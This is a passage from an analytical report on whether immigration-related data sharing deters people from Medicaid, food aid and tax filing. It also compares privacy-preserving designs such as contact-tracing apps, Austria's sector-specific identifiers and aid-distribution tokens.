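In *Episode 95* of a podcast, Alsan said Secure Communities was "best described as a data sharing program". It shared police fingerprints, though, and almost every state assured food-stamp applicants that their details would not go to ICE. The study therefore measures how far people avoid a service that promises not to share their data. Applicants still had some reason to worry, because the food-stamp form asked about everyone in the household and states checked immigration status with DHS.

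Secure Communities had almost no detectable effect on claims in "sanctuary cities", which did not consistently honour ICE's requests to hold people. Yet these cities could not opt out of the data transfer, because any fingerprints their police sent to the FBI went on to DHS. People seem to have reacted much more to the likelihood that an arrest would end in deportation than to the transfer of data. Sanctuary cities probably differ in other ways too, such as the help available to immigrants, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result.

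### Medicaid in the 1990s

Watson (2014), in *Inside the Refrigerator*, found that heavier immigration enforcement reduced Medicaid use among non-citizens' children, including children who were citizens. Enforcement rose sharply at about the time Congress cut back welfare in 1996. Immigrant families then left Medicaid in large numbers, although few of those already in the country had lost their eligibility. Other researchers had concluded that the welfare reform frightened these families away, but Watson estimated in the working-paper version that enforcement explained up to 75 per cent of the relative decline they had attributed to the reform.

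Parents of healthy children were among the most sensitive to enforcement, which suggests that families gave up coverage when they expected to need it least. This limits the immediate harm, but healthy children still need vaccinations and can have accidents.

Watson's result is also a warning about 2025, when enforcement and data sharing increased together.

### After the Medicaid and tax disclosures

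In autumn 2025, the health policy research group KFF and the New York Times surveyed immigrants (KFF, 2025). Of the immigrant adults, 51 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that health providers would share patients' information with immigration authorities, and 12 per cent had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care because of somebody's immigration status, up from 8 per cent in 2023. Among people who were probably undocumented, the share who had avoided applying rose from 27 to 46 per cent over the same period.

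Other answers in the survey suggest a smaller effect. Of those who had skipped or postponed care in the past year, 63 per cent blamed cost or lack of insurance, and 19 per cent, or 5 per cent of all immigrant adults, blamed immigration concerns. On a broader question about whether respondents or a family member had avoided care since January because of such concerns, 14 per cent said yes. The results depend so much on the wording of the question that no single figure is reliable on its own.

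Enrolment records are less open to this problem. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* (Ong, Luebeck and colleagues, 2026) examined enrolment in Medi-Cal, the state's version of Medicaid, among a group of adults who are mostly undocumented. Their enrolment rose in the first half of 2025 and then fell by about 70,000, or 4.8 per cent, by December. Enrolment among other adults on Medi-Cal fell by 2.3 per cent.

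| Part of the fall | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What the general Medi-Cal trend would predict | 33,400 | 48% |
| ICE arrests of people who may have been eligible | 13,700 | 20% |
| Left over, possibly a chilling effect | 22,900 | 33% |

The arrests figure is probably too high because not everyone ICE arrested was enrolled, and that would make the remainder too small. But the remainder is whatever the other two parts don't explain, so it could also include people whose wages rose above the limit, or who gave up when the governor proposed in May to freeze new enrolment of undocumented adults.

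In the California data, enrolment among people aged 26 to 49 fell by 5.5 per cent for Latinos and 6.0 per cent for everybody else. Fear of arrest should have affected Latinos more, since they make up most of the people ICE arrests, whereas the sharing of Medicaid files threatened non-citizens of every origin. The governor's proposal did too, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two. Enrolment also held steady through July and began to fall just as a judge barred the use of California's Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. Either the order did not reassure people or something else was driving them away.

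### Tax returns

Tax filing is in one respect a clearer test of whether data sharing deters people, because mailing a return does not involve meeting an immigration agent. Immigrants who stop filing for fear of ICE are presumably afraid of how the information on their returns will be used. Patients who avoid a clinic may instead be afraid of meeting an agent there, particularly since January 2025, when President Trump rescinded a policy against enforcement in places such as hospitals and schools (Blackburn and Callaghan, 2025, *U.S. Public Opinion About Immigration Enforcement in Sensitive Locations*).

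The evidence comes mainly from tax preparers. A Maryland firm had lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15 per cent, by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026). Preparers elsewhere told Latin Times in 2025 of declines ranging from 7 per cent to more than half. But some of the Maryland clients had been deported or had left the country, and a change in the law had made many families ineligible for the child tax credit, which removed a reason to file.

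One of the Massachusetts groups suing over the IRS data reported that the number of its clients filing with an ITIN, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, fell 25 per cent in 2025. That left just over 100 filers, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026). The group's waiting list began to shrink as soon as Trump returned to office, months before the IRS signed its agreement with ICE.

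In 2017, tax services around San Francisco similarly reported about 20 per cent fewer ITIN filers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), although the IRS had no such agreement then. A rumour of data sharing may therefore deter nearly as many people as actual sharing, but estimates from a few offices aren't enough to measure either effect.

The national number of tax returns has not collapsed. The IRS processed about 138 million individual returns in the 2025 season, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), and nearly 139 million in 2026, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). But only about 3.8 million returns for 2022 included an ITIN, according to a count cited by Brookings, a think tank. If 15 per cent of those had disappeared, the total would have fallen by about 570,000, or 0.4 per cent, which ordinary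 growth could hide. A published count of ITIN returns for 2025 and 2026 would show much more clearly whether ITIN filers stayed away.

### Separating data sharing from other fears

Latino migrants in the studies behind *Actions to respond to a troubled immigration environment* feared that health care providers cooperate with immigration officers, that their personal information isn't confidential, and that using public services could bring immigration penalties. A ban on data sharing would do little to ease the last fear, which comes largely from the "public charge" rule. Under that rule, officials can refuse permanent residence to people likely to depend on the state. In one survey cited in *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a paper on official forecasts of insurance coverage, 9.6 per cent of adults in immigrant families with children said that someone in the family had avoided public health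 insurance for fear of losing the chance of a green card.

Comparing client numbers before and after a disclosure can't separate these fears, because the numbers also reflect everything else that changed that year. Surveys can ask people for their reasons, but people may not know which of several fears was decisive. Yoo (2026), in *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care*, came closer by examining one specific event: being asked for a Social Security number or proof of legal status when seeking care or enrolling in school. Among 21,133 immigrant adults in California between 2019 and 2022, about one in six had been asked. They were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have delayed or gone without care than the rest, whose rate was 13.6 per cent, but no more likely to lack a regular doctor or clinic. Yoo cautions that the link may not be causal, since clinics may ask most often the people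 who were already inclined to put off care.

To isolate the effect of data sharing, researchers need it to change while enforcement stays the same. The court orders on Medicaid come close because, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, they protect only the states that sued.

A researcher could compare enrolment among immigrants and citizens in both groups of states, before and after each order, much as Alsan and Yang compared counties.

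The comparison would still have weaknesses. The suing states are mostly Democratic-led, while some Republican-led states are involving their own Medicaid agencies in immigration enforcement, according to Latin Times' *Republican-Led States Are Increasingly Turning Medicaid Agencies Into Immigration Enforcement Gatekeepers* (2026). Patients may not know which order covers them. Researchers also wait almost two years for the data, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, so records from 2025 should become available around 2027. *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* notes that many national health datasets don't record immigration status. Adding it would help researchers, but ICE could then request it too.

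An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Alsan and Yang cite one from 2017 in which merely mentioning immigration during a survey made Latino respondents less willing to use public services. A clinic network could send patients an accurate notice about data sharing in random order and compare how many renew their coverage, as long as everyone received the notice in time to act on it.

In Britain, the NHS service that traced patients for the Home Office became publicly known in 2014 and largely stopped in 2018. Few patients could have avoided GPs because of it before 2014. A 2020 study of tuberculosis patients in east London, by Jessica Potter and colleagues, looked at a related policy, the stricter charging of overseas patients from 2014. The typical wait between first symptoms and treatment rose by about 20 days among patients born abroad and by about two weeks among those born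 in the UK, although the UK-born group was small enough for its rise to be chance. Hospitals could report unpaid bills to the Home Office, so fear of being reported may have played some part, but the study can't separate it from fear of the bill.

### Who is deterred, and for how long

Dropping out of a program doesn't always protect people. Andrew Cohen, a lawyer with a Massachusetts health charity, says in WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* that the government probably already has enrollees' details, so staying "may be no additional risk". A family that leaves may lose its insurance while its old address remains on file.

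People may keep avoiding a service after the policy that deterred them is withdrawn. Some families still avoided public programmes after courts had blocked the first Trump administration's public charge rule and President Biden had rescinded it, according to KFF Health News. Watson expects the same with tax filing, and told the Inquirer that fewer immigrants will probably file "for many years to come".

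Most of the public is much less worried about police use of their data. In each of the British surveys on NHS addresses and passport photographs, about seven in ten people accepted the security use. Most respondents have no reason to expect a visit from immigration officers, so these results are compatible with strong deterrence in a small group. They are still a fair argument for allowing some police uses, especially where few people would give up the service. Hardly anyone will go without a passport because detectives might search its photograph, and Swedish parents kept having their babies screened after police had used the blood archive. A healthy undocumented adult can more easily skip a check-up or a tax return, and national polls include too few such people to show what they will do.

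## Systems designed to have nothing to hand over

Even a court order that bars immigration officers from using Medicaid data may not reassure patients who expect officials to break it or a higher court to lift it. A service can give a stronger assurance if it never collects the data, or if it stores them only in encrypted form and does not hold the key. Police can still get a court order against the operator, but the operator will have little to hand over.

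Most agencies instead rely on access controls, which are software rules about which staff may open which records, and audit logs, which list who opened what and when. Like the internal controls on India's NATGRID, these measures restrain individual staff but not management, which can add detectives to the list of authorised users in an afternoon. A log reveals misuse only afterwards, and only if somebody reads it. Writing for the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, Fachathaler and Lohninger (2022) made this objection in *Stammzahlenregisterbehördenverordnung 2022* to a draft regulation that required logs but did not require anyone to check them.

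### Contact tracing in Singapore and Australia

During the Covid pandemic, several governments built apps at about the same time to warn people who had recently been close to somebody infected. This allows an unusually good comparison of designs.

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones near each other exchanged codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and stored the codes they received. The health ministry made each code by encrypting a user's ID with a key it held. Someone who tested positive uploaded the stored codes, and the ministry decrypted them and phoned the contacts. Contact lists stayed on people's phones until they were uploaded, but the ministry could read any list it received.

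Singapore's ministers had promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which covers any data. The safeguards it listed were a secure platform, access for authorised officers only, and use for authorised purposes only. These did not prevent police access, because the Code authorised it. Officers had already used the data in a murder investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021).

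Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had made the promise, said he "had not thought of the CPC" at the time (Mothership, 2021). In the Parliament of Singapore's *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)* (2021), the government defended police access by arguing that a victim's family would be outraged if detectives ignored such evidence. It said police would use this access only for very serious offences, although this limit was "not in the legislation".

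The family's outrage is a serious argument, but it is also a reason for a health ministry not to hold the key, because a ministry that can read the data will face pressure from such outrage after every murder, whatever it has promised.

The government admitted its error within days, and on 2 February parliament passed a law that lets police obtain contact-tracing data only for seven categories of crime. Smart Nation Singapore's examples include murder, kidnapping, rape and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. The law narrowed the earlier power, which had no such limit, but it also authorised a use that people had been told would not happen.

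Australia's COVIDSafe used the same basic design as TraceTogether, and parliament legislated on police access within weeks of the launch. The May 2020 law made it a crime to use the data for purposes other than contact tracing, with up to five years in prison or a fine of 63,000 Australian dollars, according to the Australian Attorney-General (2020). The law also made it a crime to pressure anyone into using the app. Users had to agree before their contact data went to the national store, and the government had to delete the store when the pandemic ended.

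The law made an exception for agencies that picked up COVIDSafe data by accident, for example while copying a suspect's whole phone, but Mondaq explains that they had to delete the data once they noticed. In late 2020 the inspector-general of intelligence reported that agencies had collected some COVIDSafe data this way, and found no evidence that they had decrypted or used the data. No attempt by police to obtain the data is publicly known, so the ban is, strictly speaking, untested, though unlike most untested safeguards it has been checked by an independent inspector.

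### Luca's split keys

Luca was a private German app that replaced the paper guest lists restaurants had to keep. Guests scanned a code at the door, and the app encrypted their names, addresses and phone numbers. According to an opinion by the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021), the venue had to release the data, and only the health office could then decrypt them. The maker said the app deleted the data after 30 days. Federal law also barred health offices from passing on contact data or using them for anything except tracing.

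On 29 November 2021 a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and died a few days later. Police wanted witnesses, and the health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant at their request, according to Murphy (2022) in *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*. Investigators got the details of 21 guests. Prosecutors apologised after an outcry, The Local reported, and the state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022).

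Both the legal ban and the split keys failed. Splitting control of the data protects guests against a nosy venue owner or a lone dishonest official. But a venue will release its list whenever the health office reports an infection, so in practice the health office could open the data by itself. Investigators might have found most of the witnesses without the data, by asking the restaurant or appealing to the public.

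### The Google and Apple design

Germany also had an official app, the Corona-Warn-App, which never collected names. It used a system that Google and Apple built into their phones in May 2020. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* illustrates the system with two strangers, Alice and Bob, who talk for a while a few feet apart.

1. Once a day, Bob's phone generates a random number, called a temporary exposure key, and keeps it.
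2. The phone derives a second key from it and uses that to encrypt the current time, counted in ten-minute blocks. The result, called a rolling identifier, looks like random digits.
3. The phone broadcasts the identifier over Bluetooth and changes it about every 15 minutes, along with its Bluetooth address.
4. Alice's phone stores the identifiers it receives. It can't tell whose they are, or that two of them came from the same phone.
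5. If Bob tests positive and agrees, his phone sends up to 14 of his daily keys to the health authority's server.
6. Alice's phone downloads the keys of all new patients and recalculates the identifiers that their phones broadcast. Each key gives 144 identifiers, one for every ten-minute block in a day, so Bob's 14 keys give 2,016. If one of them is on Alice's list, her phone warns her.

The calculation works only from key to identifier, so Alice learns nothing about strangers who stay healthy. The server holds only patients' keys, without names or contacts. An order against the health authority would therefore produce a list of random numbers that every phone using the system can already download.

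Seized phones are a weaker point. Police who unlocked two phones and got past their other protections could recalculate one phone's identifiers and look for them on the other. A match would show that the owners had been near each other in the past two weeks. The companies' first draft was riskier because it gave each phone one permanent key. Anyone who extracted that key could have recognised the phone's identifiers from any date, such as in old recordings from Bluetooth receivers at a station. InfoQ (2020) reports that the companies switched to random daily keys because of such attacks on seized devices.

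No police force is known to have obtained contact data from this system. 9to5Mac (2022), reporting on Mainz, noted that investigators couldn't abuse it as they had abused Luca, because it doesn't track locations. However, in 2021 the security firm AppCensus found that Android phones copied the identifiers into a system log that some preinstalled apps could read.

| System | Who could read the contacts or visits | Rule on police use | Known police use |
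|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Health ministry, after an upload | Any offence at first, then seven categories | A murder investigation |
| Luca | Health office, once the venue released them | Banned | 21 guests in Mainz |
| COVIDSafe | Health officials, if the user agreed to upload | Crime, up to five years in prison | None |
| Google and Apple | Nobody; each phone checks its own list | Differed by country | None |

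Because of this privacy, health officials couldn't phone a contact who ignored the warning or see that many infections came from one nightclub. Singapore's government considered the design in 2020 and decided it would be less effective there. That was a reasonable judgement about fighting an epidemic, but it also left the data open to police.

### Austria's identifiers

A system can warn people about infection without knowing their names, but a housing office has to know who its claimants are. Designers of identity systems therefore aim only to stop offices from linking their records. India copied one Aadhaar number into many registers, while Austria introduced a different identifier for each sector of government in 2004.

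*bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) explains that the method is to encrypt and then hash. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text. *Austrian E-Government Infrastructure* (Theuermann, 2019) gives an example with real values.

1. A resident has the base number 000247681888 in the population register.
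2. The register authority pads this number to 16 bytes and encrypts it with a key that only it holds. The result is the source number, Qq03dPrgcHsx3G0lKSH6SQ==, which other offices may not store.
3. For the housing office, the authority adds a fixed prefix and the sector code BW, for building and housing.
4. It hashes the combined text and gets j/NxdRQhp+tNyE9WhHdBSYuy3hA=, which goes into the housing file.

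For the police, the authority repeats the last two steps with the code SO, for security and order, and gets an entirely different identifier of the same length. If Austrian police investigating arson got a housing office's list of claimants that contained only identifiers, software comparing it with police files would find no match, even if the same person were in both. The sector codes and the hash function are public, but the housing office can't calculate the police identifier without the source number, and it can't get that number from its own identifier.

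The encryption step matters because a 12-digit base number has only a trillion possible values. If the authority hashed it directly, anyone with a good graphics card could try all of them within minutes and build a table linking every sector.

### How Austrian offices could still join records

Real housing files contain names. When someone logs in to the Austrian government's website, the site receives their name and date of birth along with the identifier, according to the notice at oesterreich.gv.at. If 500 Austrians share a name, the chance that another of them has the same date of birth as a given man is about one in 60, because living people have about 30,000 possible birth dates. Police could therefore match most claimants by name and date of birth. The separate identifiers prevent an exact join, but they protect people well only in files from which an office has removed the names.

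Austrian law also allows offices to exchange data. An office with a legal basis can request another sector's identifier, but the authority encrypts it so that only the office receiving the data can read it. The rule is in JUSLINE's *§ 13 E-GovG Weitere Garantien zum Schutz von bPK*. The encryption also includes a changing element, so the encrypted version can't serve as a common identifier. The housing office could send the police its list with these codes attached, and the police could decrypt them and match their files. Offices that transfer data regularly apply on a standard form, the Stammzahlenregisterbehörde's *Ausstattung mit verschlüsselten bereichsspezifischen Personenkennzeichen (vbPK)* (2024).

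Joining records in bulk by identifier therefore requires help from a third body, which can refuse and will have a record of the request. Fachathaler and Lohninger call the system a "firewall" that Austria deliberately built between parts of the state. They complained that the 2022 draft didn't explain why an office might need identifiers from a sector where it has no duties.

The register authority can link records across all sectors and identify anyone. It takes part in every login that uses these identifiers, so it learns who uses which service and when. It handles more than 2.5 billion queries a year. A-SIT Plus' *ID Austria Technisches Whitepaper* (2021) states that the interior ministry, which is in charge of the police, operated the register on the authority's behalf. Krenn and colleagues propose letting people calculate their own identifiers and prove mathematically that the result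 is correct. In tests this took a few milliseconds. It would hide logins from the authority, but the authority could still link records, because Austrian law requires that ability.

Protection also depends on how the sectors are drawn. The Austrian Federal Chancellery's *E-Government-Bereichsabgrenzungsverordnung* (2004) puts residence registration, passports, elections and immigration matters in one sector. An immigration office could therefore share an identifier with the population register, which holds every resident's address. However, the regulation requires separate subdivisions for legally incompatible uses.

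Germany, by contrast, is adding its existing tax number to 51 public registers under a 2021 law, so that citizens needn't submit the same documents repeatedly (Gesamtsteuerung Registermodernisierung, 2022). Germany's data protection authorities had recommended separate identifiers like Austria's.

### Aid without a central register

Aid agencies hold some of the most dangerous lists, because the people on them are often fleeing a government or an armed group. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, which then passed their details to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to check who could return. The agency replied that it had asked for consent, but refugees also had to register to get aid.

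*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes an aid-distribution system, designed with the International Committee of the Red Cross, that doesn't need a central database of recipients. Each household carries a token, such as a smart card, that stores its entitlement. At a distribution point, the token proves that the household is owed, say, two sacks of rice, and it can do so only once per round.

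Donors still want to know that staff haven't stolen any rice. A standard technique for such audits is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope with a number inside. Staff can't change the number later, and an auditor can't read it unless staff open it. The commitments for individual households can be combined into one that contains their total. If 200 households collected 500 sacks, staff open only the combined commitment, and the auditor compares 500 with the warehouse records without learning what any household received.

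That design suits fixed packages of goods, but families often know best what they need. *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a smart card with a budget that recipients can spend at different vendors.

Both teams proved their security claims mathematically and tested whether the systems could cope with large numbers of people. No police force or army is known to have tried to extract data from either system. Someone must still decide who qualifies, so officials will learn some names at registration and could keep their own list. A soldier can also take the cards or watch the queue.

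### Fingerprints on the card

EU countries must store two fingerprints on the chip of each identity card. A man in Wiesbaden wanted a card without them, and the city refused. On 21 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the requirement is compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards*).

However, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-61/22* (2024) declared the regulation invalid because lawmakers had used the wrong legal basis. It kept the rules in force until the end of 2026 at the latest to allow time for a replacement, which the Council adopted in June 2025. In EDRi's *Mandatory fingerprints on IDs will be up for re-negotiation* (2024), the campaign group behind the lawsuit called the ruling a small victory, but applicants still have to give their fingerprints.

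When the prints are stored only on the cards, police can check whether a card belongs to its holder, but they can't search millions of chips for a match to a print from a crime scene. EU Reporter recounts that in an earlier case about passports, the court observed that comparing a print with a database can reveal whether someone was in a particular place. The court also noted that the passport rules provided for storage only in the passport itself.

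Neither ruling prevents a country from building a database under its own law. France keeps passport applicants' fingerprints in a central system called TES. EU rules require authorities to delete fingerprints taken for identity cards within 90 days of issuing the card, unless other EU or national law requires the data. Storing the prints only on the chip is therefore a strong safeguard in Germany, which keeps no central copy, but each country's parliament can decide whether to keep one.

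### What design can't remove

A housing office has to know a claimant's address, but it may not need other details. For example, the tax office could tell it whether a claimant's income is below the limit without revealing the figure. Designs that minimise data therefore give the least protection to addresses, which are what immigration officers want most. ICE sought them from Medicaid and the US tax authority, and the Home Office sought them from the NHS.

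A government can also order a redesign. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for stored data from British users, after the Home Office reportedly ordered it to provide access. Phone-based systems are especially vulnerable to such orders because they depend on updates, and one update could make every phone upload its contact list.

Companies can also resist such changes. In April 2021 Google and Apple blocked an update to the Covid app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload the venues they had visited. The update was meant to help health officials, not police, but it broke the companies' rules against collecting location data. Blocking it protected users, but it also meant two foreign companies overruled an elected government on a public health question.

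Scheduled deletion helps mainly against slow requests, such as the Indian petitions for Aadhaar records that took years. Detectives who act quickly can still get the data, as they did in Mainz. Prosecutors in many countries can also order a company to preserve records it would otherwise erase. A deletion schedule covers only the operator's own copy, not copies it has shared, such as ICE's Medicaid file.
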